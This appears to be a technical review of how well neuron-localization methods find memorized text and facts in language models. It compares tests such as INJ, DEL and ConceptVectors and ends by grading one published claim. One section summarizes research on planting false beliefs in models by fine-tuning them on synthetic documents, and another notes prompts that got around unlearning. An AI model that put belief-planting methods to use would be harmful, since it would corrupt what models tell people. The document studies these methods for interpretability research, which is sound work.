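| Integrated gradients | 40.8 / 3.4 | 30.3 / 2.1 | 32.3 / 4.9 |
| Activations | 29.5 / 4.7 | 25.5 / 6.1 | 26.8 / 8.1 |
| Random neurons | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.2 |

Ablating the neurons that any of the methods picks damages the target far more than ablating random neurons does, and it damages the target more than other texts. Even after the neurons Hard Concrete picks are ablated, Pythia-6.9B predicts about 42% of the target's tokens correctly. Some of these predictions may never have depended on memory, since a model can often guess the next word of an English sentence.

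Turning neurons off raised perplexity on random text only slightly. In Pythia-6.9B, perplexity started at 5.24 and rose by 0.52 with Hard Concrete and 0.37 with integrated gradients. With only 0.1% of the neurons off, integrated gradients raised it more, by 0.27 compared with 0.16 for Hard Concrete.

### Ranking by selectivity

Hard Concrete erases the most of the target text in Pythia-6.9B, but it also does the most harm to other memorized texts. For removing one text and keeping the rest, the ratio of target text lost to other text lost matters. Removing random neurons gives a ratio of about 1, because it damages the target and the other texts equally.

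| Method | GPT-2 XL, 0.1% / 0.5% off | Pythia-2.8B, 0.1% / 0.5% off | Pythia-6.9B, 0.1% / 0.5% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 14.4 / 11.9 | 7.8 / 5.1 | 7.7 / 3.9 |
| Slimming | 8.7 / 9.0 | 5.3 / 6.4 | 5.7 / 4.3 |
| Zero-Out | 9.6 / 9.6 | 13.5 / 10.4 | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 / 12.0 | 18.6 / 14.4 | 7.3 / 6.6 |
| Activations | 4.9 / 6.3 | 4.2 / 4.2 | 4.6 / 3.3 |

With 0.5% of Pythia-6.9B's neurons turned off, the order of the top three methods reverses, with integrated gradients first, then Slimming, then Hard Concrete. In Pythia-2.8B, integrated gradients and Zero-Out move ahead of the two pruning-based methods. The Activations method stays last.

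The reversal is partly a result of comparing methods at different levels of erasure. Going from 0.1% to 0.5% in Pythia-6.9B doubles Hard Concrete's effect on the target, from 29.2 to 57.7 points, but nearly quadruples the harm to other texts, from 3.8 to 14.7. A method that erases less therefore tends to look more selective. A fairer comparison sets Hard Concrete at 0.1% against integrated gradients at 0.5%, because they erase similar amounts:

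| Model | Hard Concrete, 0.1% off: target / others | Integrated gradients, 0.5% off: target / others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 34.6 / 2.4 | 40.8 / 3.4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 29.0 / 3.7 | 30.3 / 2.1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 29.2 / 3.8 | 32.3 / 4.9 |

Integrated gradients is clearly more selective in Pythia-2.8B. In the other two models the methods are about equally selective, but Hard Concrete needs only a fifth as many neurons. So neither method is best overall on DEL, and the choice depends on how much of the text must be removed.

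### Confusion among related texts

Ablating the neurons found for one text harms some other texts more than others. Chang and colleagues measured this effect in GPT-2 XL for every text in their collection. Erasing one mailing address with Hard Concrete also damaged other addresses. Poems, Shakespeare and the Bible interfered with one another, and ablating one small set of neurons affected the model's recall of both the order of the zodiac signs and the order of the planets.

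Chang and colleagues offer two explanations. Hard Concrete may fail to separate neurons specific to one text from those used for the whole category, or GPT-2 XL may use the same neurons for several related texts. In the second case, even a perfect method could not erase one text alone. They also found web pages that quote several poems and books together, which could have led the model to store those quotations jointly.

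The other localization methods produced similar patterns of confusion, which makes shared neurons somewhat more likely, but all the methods might also be picking up neurons for poetic language or for the format of an address. INJ can't distinguish these explanations because it plants only one sentence in each copy. It is also debatable whether losing a second Bible verse should count as an error. Chang and colleagues say it depends on the purpose of localization.

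### One layer or many

Chang and colleagues used integrated gradients scores to compare switching off 0.1% of the neurons in each of 47 GPT-2 XL layers, about 300 in total, with switching off the 300 highest-scoring neurons in a single layer. Spreading the ablation across layers erased more of the target than concentrating it in any one layer except the lowest, where it also badly damaged recall of the other memorized texts. With Zero-Out and Activations, the spread-out ablation erased more of the target than switching off five times as many neurons in one layer, again except near the bottom of the model.

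Chang and colleagues conclude that the model distributes its memory of a text over many layers. The result rules out the simplest alternative, that one layer's feed-forward block stores nearly all of it. But 300 neurons are almost 5% of a layer, so ablating that many in a single layer soon uses up its important neurons and removes unimportant ones as well. Later layers may also compensate more easily for a gap in one layer than for small gaps in every layer. And some of the neurons in the 47 layers may process the text without storing it. They did not run this comparison with Hard Concrete or Slimming, which would have needed new masks for each layer.

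### What the agreement between INJ and DEL can show

In both tests, Chang and colleagues rank Hard Concrete slightly ahead of Slimming, then Zero-Out and integrated gradients, then Activations. Because the rankings match, they argue that the two tests reflect the same underlying ability. Their significance tests support part of this order. On DEL, Hard Concrete erased significantly more than integrated gradients in all six combinations of model and ablation size, and Slimming did so in five.

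Two random orders of five methods have a 1 in 120 chance of matching, so a full match would be fairly strong evidence. But the order within the first two pairs varies between settings in both tests. If only the three groups count (the two pairs and the remaining method), the chance of a random match rises to 1 in 30. Hard Concrete and Slimming are also similar, since both learn a mask. If they count as one method, only four remain, and a random order puts any given one first a quarter of the time.

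The match also depends on ranking the methods only by the loss of the target text. INJ has no measure equivalent to the harm done to other memorized texts, and ranking by selectivity gives a different order.

The two tests sometimes rank methods differently on the same model. When facts were planted in 0.1% of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B, Activations found more of those neurons than integrated gradients did. But on texts the same model had memorized naturally, ablating the 0.1% of neurons chosen by Activations lowered the target's score by 11.5 points, compared with 16.9 for integrated gradients. This fits the suspicion that planting lengthens value vectors and so helps a method that measures their length, though the texts in the two tests also differ.

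The agreement between the two tests still makes it unlikely that the pruning-based methods score higher only because the information was planted, and a new method that failed INJ would probably do poorly on natural text. But the agreement does not show that the size of the scores carries over. Hard Concrete's recall of 46% in INJ is no reason to think that it finds 46% of the neurons that hold a naturally memorized poem. Both tests also cover only feed-forward neurons, so they could agree perfectly while missing whatever the attention blocks store.

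### Where models keep text they memorized naturally

Some studies of natural memorization do examine attention, and they found an important part of the memorization there. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model. Given the first 50 tokens of each of 13,450 paragraphs from its training data, the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 442 of them.

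The search for the responsible weights used a loss that makes one memorized paragraph less likely while keeping the model's output on non-memorized paragraphs the same. The gradients were spread over many layers and components, but a matrix in one of layer 1's attention heads stood out. This head mostly attends to rare words, which can strongly affect recall. In one paragraph, replacing "email", about 20 tokens before the continuation began, left only the first five tokens of the continuation correct.

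Stoehr and colleagues then trained only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. After ten steps, the model had forgotten more of the memorized paragraphs than when they trained all the weights, with less change to the other paragraphs. Training a random 0.1% did not work at all. By contrast, Lee and colleagues found random regions as good as the true one for removal, but they used regions of 10% and raised the learning rate for each region until the model had forgotten nearly everything. The results may differ because random weights need larger steps, and 0.1% of a small model may be too few weights to remove the paragraphs.

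*Guess or Recall?* disputes how far the finding about this attention head applies. It sorts memorized texts into those a model can largely guess from the opening, such as a repeated pattern, and those it has to recall. Small classifiers trained on Pythia's attention patterns could distinguish guessed, recalled and non-memorized texts, with an F1 score of at least 89% for each class. They did much worse with an older four-class scheme based partly on how often a text was duplicated, where the lowest F1 score for a class was 64.7%. Guessed texts involved attention in the lower layers, while recalled texts relied on links between neighbouring tokens in the upper layers. On this view, the head in layer 1 is mostly involved in guessing.

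Guessing may affect DEL too. When Huang and colleagues inspected the texts that Pythia-6.9B seemed to have memorized from very few appearances, 54% were templates whose variable details were usually in the prompt, and 17% followed a pattern such as a number sequence. DEL removes highly repetitive texts but not templates. Its Pythia collection includes a publisher's notice about special editions and a stock legal definition of a personal computer. If a model can predict much of such a text from its opening, the neurons a method finds may have more to do with producing legal English than with recalling that particular text.

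Eichin and colleagues measured how updates made during Pythia's training affected texts that the final model had memorized. They left out code and texts with repeating parts, which are the easiest to guess. The updates that taught a text were still concentrated in the lower layers, especially in their feed-forward blocks. However, most of the weights whose removal stopped the model from reciting a text were in attention blocks, and in models of up to 1 billion weights, changing a single attention head was enough to stop it.

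These studies may disagree about layers because one measures attention patterns and the others measure gradients. But none of them supports the even spread over feed-forward neurons that INJ creates. A method could do well on INJ and still be unable to find a text that depends on one attention head near the bottom of the model.

### Late and intense training

INJ also plants its sentence at an unusual time, after training has finished, when the model has a full set of features to build on. In the work by Eichin and colleagues, Pythia-1B began to memorize texts within the first 1% of training. Its loss on texts that it later recited began to separate from its loss on comparable texts after 256 steps if the texts appeared more than five times in the data, and after about 1,000 steps if they were rarer. After 10,000 steps, the model already predicted more than 80% of the memorized texts' tokens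 correctly.

A memory formed in ordinary training must also last through the rest of training. Eichin and colleagues found that updates from other text repeatedly weakened the model's memory of frequently repeated passages, which may be why those passages needed so many repetitions. Such updates did little to weaken the memory of rarer memorized texts. They simulated the updates at saved versions of the model and studied only 32 texts of each kind, so the details are uncertain. INJ has no updates from other text, because the model trains only on the planted sentence. Boglioni and colleagues criticize INJ for leaving out general language modelling.

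LACUNA includes ordinary text, but its planted data averages 2.8 million tokens of texts and questions per person. Few private individuals' phone numbers get close to that much exposure on the web.

Late training can also disturb what a model already knows. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes models trained on facts about one set of individuals and then on facts about new ones. In the first few hundred steps on the new data, the models lost much of their ability to recall the old facts and learned almost nothing about the new people. Repeating some of the old data reduced the forgetting. One proposed explanation is that the new associations corrupt existing ones in the feed-forward blocks. Another is that training disrupts the attention patterns needed for recall but leaves the stored facts mostly intact. INJ freezes the attention blocks, which would prevent the second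 kind of damage, but Chang and colleagues do not report what else their trained copies forgot.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Training on a single subject can leave marks that ordinary training does not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes, 20 of them to accept an invented fact. They looked for traces as follows:

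1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 unrelated web texts.
2. Subtract one model's running state from the other's at each of the first five tokens, halfway through the layers.
3. Average the differences over all the texts.
4. Translate the average into words, or add it to the running state while the fine-tuned model writes.

The words often named the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web texts were unrelated to it. For a model taught false facts about baking cakes, they included "culinary". An AI agent given these clues and allowed to ask the models five questions identified the general subject in 91% of cases. An agent without the clues identified it in 39%, even with 50 questions.

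Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. When every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by making text about cakes more likely all the time. Consistent with this, removing the average difference made the models worse on the fine-tuning documents but made two of the three better on ordinary text. Training a model broadly as a chat assistant left almost no such trace.

The same could easily happen in INJ. A planted value vector adds hᵢ · Δvᵢ to the running state whenever its neuron is active, whatever the text is about, and INJ never trains the model on other text that would correct this. Nobody has measured such traces in INJ's copies, and the five localization methods don't compare a copy with its original. But a neuron that pushes towards one sentence regardless of the topic is unusual, and perhaps easy to find.

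LACUNA should have less of this problem because its mixture has more ordinary text than personal data. In the experiments of Minder and colleagues, mixing in one ordinary document for every ten about the false fact weakened the traces considerably, and with equal numbers the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. However, one of the three models, Llama 3.2 1B, learned the false facts less well when the data was mixed.

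### Where fine-tuned facts go when every weight can change

Most of the evidence on memorization in ordinary training concerns verbatim text. For facts, researchers have mainly studied models fine-tuned without masks that limit which weights can change. These studies show roughly where a new fact is stored, but not exactly which weights hold it.

In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on text about invented films, using ten templates for each of 1,000 sets of film details. They then ran the original model on a prompt such as a headline naming one actor, switching to the fine-tuned weights only at certain tokens. If the model could name the co-star, the fine-tuned weights at those tokens were enough to retrieve the fact.

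Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token before the answer recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, while using them everywhere else recovered almost none. In some cases one place was enough. Nief and colleagues call the process at the name "enrichment", because the model attaches the film details to the actor as it processes the name. They call the process at the last token "recall".

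They also compared models that had learned the form of the task with models that had learned the particular film details. In Gemma and Llama 3, the recall step depended mainly on late feed-forward blocks and the attention blocks' output matrix. Leaving out that matrix clearly lowered accuracy. INJ freezes it, so training can store the new text in only part of the space it would normally use. But the result may apply less to INJ's own models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia, because recall at the last token was much weaker in them.

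Enrichment resembles what Meng and colleagues found for facts from ordinary training, where the feed-forward blocks had most of their effect at the end of the subject's name. So fine-tuned facts may share at least one route with natural ones. In a more natural test, Nief and colleagues trained Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about recent films, with five rewordings of each. Together, the same two places again recovered nearly all of the accuracy, but each recovered less by itself.

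*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares the original Llama-3.1-8B with the version trained to follow instructions. Causal tracing on statements about which country a city is in gave almost the same locations in both models. Broad training after the main run therefore seems to leave existing facts in place. This is only weak evidence of where a fact learned late would be stored, and causal tracing doesn't identify weights directly.

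There is thus no direct comparison of the weights behind a fine-tuned fact with those behind a similar fact learned in ordinary training. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memory may not be very localized in models where every weight takes part in every prediction. LACUNA can't test this because it is designed to confine its planted data to known weights.

### Many wordings and links to other facts

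INJ's single sentence also differs greatly from the way facts appear on the web. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and tested how far each behaved like real knowledge. For each claim, they had a language model write 40,000 documents of many kinds, such as news articles and textbooks, then trained Llama on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

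After being trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450 °F, which is 100 degrees too hot, the model used that temperature when asked to write software for a smart oven. Most of the planted claims also affected its answers to questions several steps removed, and the model kept to them when another AI model argued against them. A linear probe often classified these claims as true. Much of this effect came from training on varied documents, and training on paraphrases of one description did not generalize as well.

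When Slocum and colleagues instead inserted the claims with AlphaEdit, one sentence at a time, the model might reproduce one consequence of a claim but did not connect it with the rest. For some claims, no method fully worked. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

Planted facts can behave much like natural ones if the training data is varied and the claim is plausible. LACUNA partly meets these conditions, with articles, forum posts, reviews and marketplace listings about each person. INJ does not try to meet them. The models of Slocum and colleagues, however, have no ground-truth weights, so they can't be used to score a localization method.

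Real facts also form patterns that a model can use when it learns something else. Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested this in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, using relations such as the one between a place and its continent. They assigned each continent an arbitrary animal, then trained a model to say that the emblem of Paris is a crab, without telling it that the animal depends on the continent. If the model uses its knowledge that Paris and Munich are both in Europe, it should also say that Munich's emblem is a crab.

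This was possible for some relations but not others, even when the model could recall both equally well. The best predictor was how well a simple linear probe could read the original answers from the model's activations before the new training. Across 70 relations, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of 11 models. It was still between 0.70 and 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze accounted for recall, the number of answers and training examples, and how common the subjects were in training text.

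Two facts that a model recalls equally well may therefore be represented in different ways, and a method that locates one kind may not locate the other. A random driver's license number has no pattern of this sort. Its unpredictability makes it suitable for planting but a poor substitute for a fact such as Munich being in Europe.

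## What should be shown before a fact is called localized

A large drop in recall after ablation does not by itself show where a fact is stored. The ablated neurons might respond only to one wording of the question, or the model might need them to recall every text it knows. Researchers have proposed a check for each error, mostly in separate papers, but they seldom apply both to the same claim.

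### Stating the claim

Nobody can test a claim until it is precise. It should specify:

- the fact, and the range of prompts that count as asking for it;
- the sense of "localized": representational (a few units are enough to read the fact out), causal (intervening on a few units changes recall) or editable (updating a few weights changes the fact);
- the unit, such as a neuron, a single weight or a direction in the running state;
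- the budget, meaning how many units the claim allows and how to count them;
- the measurement procedure.

Whether a fact counts as localized can depend on how the test is specified. "0.5% of neurons" could mean 0.5% of each layer or of the whole model, and an ablation could set the neurons to zero or to their average. A fact spread over thousands of neurons might also correspond to a single direction in the running state, so it could count as localized when measured by directions but not when measured by neurons.

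The prompts should include paraphrases, because Chen and colleagues found that erasing the neurons for one phrasing often barely affected the others. Without them, an experimenter can mistake neurons that process a phrase for neurons that hold a fact. The safest design picks the neurons with some wordings and tests them with others. LACUNA allows this for planted data, because Boglioni and colleagues supply reworded questions about both the people to forget and the people to keep. When the target is the exact wording of a memorized sequence, the equivalent test is to vary the length of the opening.

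### Ruling out other explanations

Comparing the units a method selects with a random set of the same size guards against crediting the method with an effect that almost any set of units would have. For example, Wang and Veitch found that well-optimized edits to random attention heads did about as well as edits to the heads a probe had picked.

One random set is not enough, because it could be unusually good or bad. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) uses 100 random circuits, where a circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a task. It tests whether the proposed circuit beats at least 90% of random circuits in general. To pass at the 5% significance level, the proposed circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100 drawn.

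The next check is for harm to other knowledge. In DEL, Chang and colleagues measure this harm by testing all the other memorized texts. For a fact, the most useful comparisons are closely related facts. Suppose that after some neurons are ablated, a model can no longer name Dublin as the capital of Ireland. If it also gets Ireland's currency wrong, the neurons may represent Ireland, and if it gets the capital of France wrong, they may represent capitals in general.

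A fact may also have several routes through the model. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports that LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B have multiple equivalent paths for the same fact, and that these paths often skip layers. Experimenters should therefore test whether the remaining weights can still produce the fact, or they may mistake one route for the only one. Deeb and Roger propose a strict test for removal methods, in which an attacker gets some of the removed facts and tries to recover others that can't be guessed from them. The same test would work after an ablation if the experimenter kept the chosen neurons off while retraining the rest.

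Results should be stable too, since a single run may be one draw from a noisy procedure. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) separates two sources of instability: the sample of examples, and choices in the method, such as what replaces an ablated activation. It compares two results A and B with the Jaccard index,

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they share nothing. Two lists of equal length that have half their neurons in common score only 1/3.

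*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) applies this index to circuits found from four samples of 1,000 examples each. It proposes a method whose circuits overlap more than a standard method's and preserve the model's behaviour about as well. It also finds that different prompt templates activate distinct circuits and recommends analysing them separately. Averaging over paraphrases of a fact can therefore hide disagreement between them, so a study should report the overlap between wordings as well as the average.

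Most localization methods return a fixed percentage of neurons even when many of the choices are close calls. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes an alternative for image classifiers that repeats the search under 1,000 random deletions and includes a component only if it comes up often enough. Across 40 runs on each of 100 image classes, the average overlap was 0.973. But stability doesn't guarantee correctness, since a method that always picked the neurons for commas would be perfectly stable without locating the fact.

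A planted test measures correctness directly. It should use the same model the claim is about, because a method's recall can differ a lot between models, as it did in INJ. The report should give precision alongside recall, since a method can raise its recall just by selecting more neurons.

The checks take different forms depending on the sense of "localized". A stated unit and budget and stable results matter equally in all three.

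| Check | Representational | Causal | Editable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | A probe works on wordings it was not trained on | Ablation lowers recall for new wordings | The new answer appears for new wordings |
| Random control | A probe on equally many random units does worse | Ablating random units does less | An equally well-optimized edit elsewhere does worse |
| Related facts | The probe distinguishes the fact from its neighbours | The neighbours survive | Neighbours stay the same, except where the edit implies a change |
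| Rest of the model | A probe on the remaining units fails | The remaining units cannot produce the fact | The old answer does not return after further tuning |
| Planted test | The probe picks out the planted neurons | The intervention picks out the planted neurons | Changing the planted weights works better than changing random ones |

Passing a check in one column does not guarantee passing the same check in another. Lee and colleagues knew exactly where they had planted their forget set, but removing it from that region worked no better on their measures than removing it from a random region.

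### ConceptVectors

Planted tests say little about where ordinary training puts knowledge. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked for a reference that would. Their benchmark, ConceptVectors, uses value vectors in LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, each of which has 352,256. They chose the vectors as follows:

1. Score every value vector against the model's vocabulary, and drop the 30% in each layer that promote tokens least strongly.
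2. Have OpenAI's GPT-4 rate how clearly the 200 top-ranked tokens of each remaining vector express one concept.
3. Inspect the best ones by hand and keep those with a specific concept, using only the middle and upper layers.
4. Have GPT-4 write ten questions about each concept, and record the model's answers.
5. Add random noise to the vector. Keep it only if the answers about its concept change substantially and the answers about five other concepts stay similar.

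One vector in layer 20 of the LLaMA model has "Harry", "Pot", "Hog" and "Row" among its top tokens, and Hong and colleagues label it "Harry Potter". The noise test ruled out 90 of 375 candidates, leaving 285.

Hong and colleagues then tested removal methods on these concepts. Methods that fine-tune the model changed its answers a great deal but hardly changed the vectors, whose top tokens before and after had a Jaccard index of at least 0.95. On ten of the LLaMA concepts, prompts designed to get around the removal usually raised the vectors' activations again, from an average of 2.14 to 3.07 after one method. For comparison, they built an oracle that adds noise to the concept's one vector and then trains that vector to make text about the concept less likely. This lowered the model's scores on questions about the concept by about 50% to 70%, while damaging a random concept vector barely changed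 those scores.

ConceptVectors partly answers the circularity objection. The vocabulary reading uses only the weights and the noise test uses the model's answers, so the two can disagree, and they did for almost a quarter of the candidates. The list is therefore better supported than the output of any single method.

But the noise test is limited evidence, because the noise could disrupt answers about Harry Potter even if the original vector contributed little to them. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 4,096 entries, so its length is about 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4. The oracle's results on the LLaMA model imply that the original vectors were only about a fifth as long. The test therefore replaces a short vector with a much longer random one, which enters the running state whenever the neuron is active. Setting the activation to zero would be a cleaner test.

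The oracle also harmed unrelated answers. The LLaMA model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with the wording of the original answers, was 0.46 on the target concept and 0.53 on the others. Noise in another concept's vector did little harm by itself, so the extra training probably caused most of this damage.

The list is also incomplete, because Hong and colleagues chose concepts that were easy to find and looked only at feed-forward blocks. They expect that other parameters encode the same concepts. A method that picks a neuron outside the list may therefore be right, so the list can't be used to calculate precision. It can show that a method missed an obvious vector, although it favours methods that also project vectors onto the vocabulary. Its vectors correspond to concepts, such as Harry Potter, so they don't show where any one fact about him is stored.

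### What research on circuits already does

Researchers who study circuits have the same problem of not knowing the right answer, and they have built models in which they do know it. An existing tool called Tracr turns a short program into a transformer, but most of the resulting weights are zero, which is nothing like a trained model. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 small and more realistic models to follow known circuits. Their training combines four steps:

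1. Assign each step of the known algorithm to a part of the new model, such as an attention head.
2. Run the model on one input, but give one assigned part the activation it has on another input. Train the model to respond as the algorithm would to the same swap.
3. Make the same kind of swap in a part with no assigned step, and train the model so that its answer stays correct.
4. Train the model to give the right answers without any swaps.

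Without step 3, parts outside the circuit still affected the output in many of the models. INJ has a similar weakness, because frozen neurons can contribute to recalling the planted sentence. Experimenters could reduce this with a version of step 3, swapping the activations of neurons outside the chosen set while training the chosen value vectors, until the model could recite the sentence despite the swaps. The recall would still depend on the attention blocks, but less of it should depend on neurons that count as wrong in INJ.

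Because they knew the right answer, Gupta and colleagues could distinguish methods that had seemed about equally good on circuits found by hand. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat a method that learns a mask over components (p ≈ 0.0004). In INJ, however, the methods that learn masks did best. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the mask method did worse in their test partly because their construction left the models with very small gradients, which would handicap a method that learns from gradients. Building in the answer can therefore favour some methods for reasons that don't apply to ordinary models, just as longer value vectors may help Activations in INJ.

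The models are also tiny, and each performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on them cannot be trusted on large models. Their claim seems too strong if tiny gradients can cause the failure.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark combines known and unknown answers. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, measure how much of a model's behaviour a circuit C preserves with

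f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. They calculate f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and summarize the whole curve. No method can then win because of a lucky cut-off. They also compare every method with random circuits and keep a private test set, which for one task contains names and objects that never appear in the public data.

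Mueller and colleagues' benchmark consists mostly of four ordinary models, but it also includes a small one with a known circuit. One method they tested replaces the signal on a single connection at a time and measures the exact effect, much as Zero-Out does for neurons. On a sentence-completion task in GPT-2, its curve was 0.02 away from perfect, the closest of any method, while random circuits were 0.75 away. On the model with the known circuit, its AUC was 0.28, compared with 0.44 for random scores and 0.81 for the best method. The comparison isn't clean, because the models differ and the exact method was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. Still, the result is a good reason not to accept preserved behaviour as proof that a method has found the right components.

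*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on this benchmark, in which combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well. Nobody appears to have tried either technique on INJ, though it would be easy to combine methods there by averaging the rankings from Hard Concrete and integrated gradients.

Shi and colleagues' three strictest tests could also be adapted to facts:

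- **Equivalence:** the circuit alone should be about as likely to outperform the full model on a random example as the other way round.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing one from an irrelevant path that the experimenters added on purpose.

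Two circuits compiled from programs passed all three tests. Two well-known circuits in GPT-2 failed all three, one for choosing the right name in a sentence and one for choosing a later year. Both still did better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Removing about half of the connections in the circuit for years did not make it less faithful to the model.

Minimality is probably the most useful of the three for knowledge localization. An experimenter could add random neurons to a method's list, measure how much each one matters, and discard any original neuron that matters no more than the random ones. This would show how much of a fixed 0.5% is needed for the fact.

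Shi and colleagues also warn against relying on ablation alone. When they replaced activations with those from a second input, removing the whole model sometimes did less damage than removing only the circuit. This did not happen when they set activations to zero, as DEL does.

### Grading one published claim

Chang and colleagues report that ablating the 0.5% of neurons picked by Hard Concrete makes Pythia-6.9B forget 57.7% of a memorized text's tokens on average. The table compares this claim with the requirements.

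| Requirement | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Stated target, with paraphrases | 48 tokens that follow a fixed 32-token opening | Met for a text, but not for a fact |
| Stated unit and budget | About 2,500 feed-forward neurons, spread evenly over all layers except the lowest | Met |
| Equal-sized random control | Random neurons cost the text 0.2 points | Met |
| Harm to the target only | Other memorized texts lose 14.7 points | Partly met |
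| Rest of the model cannot produce it | The model still predicts about 42% of the tokens; no retraining | Not shown |
| Stable over seeds and prompts | No comparison of the neurons found in repeated runs | Not shown |
| Planted test on the same model | Recall of 82.3% and precision of 16.5% for a list of this length | Partly met |

The random control is easy to beat, because most random neurons probably do little for any particular text. Neurons that Hard Concrete found for a different text would be a harder control, and the published figures already include it. A text loses 14.7 points on average when experimenters ablate the neurons found for another text. By this comparison, only about 43 of the 57.7 points that the target text loses are specific to it.

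Precision in the planted test also depends on the size of the planted set. The 16.5% figure comes from planting in 0.1% of the neurons, which makes the list five times as long as the planted set. When the list and the planted set are the same size, precision rises to 46.4%. Nobody knows how many neurons hold a naturally memorized text, so we can't tell from either figure how many of the 2,500 are correct.

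The evidence supports the causal claim that recitation of a text depends strongly on a small set of neurons that Hard Concrete finds, some of which also matter for other texts. It does not support the claim that the text is stored only in those neurons. The easiest gap to fill is whether Hard Concrete finds the same neurons when run with a new random seed. It takes about a minute per text, so repeating it on all 500 test texts would take a little over eight hours on one graphics card.
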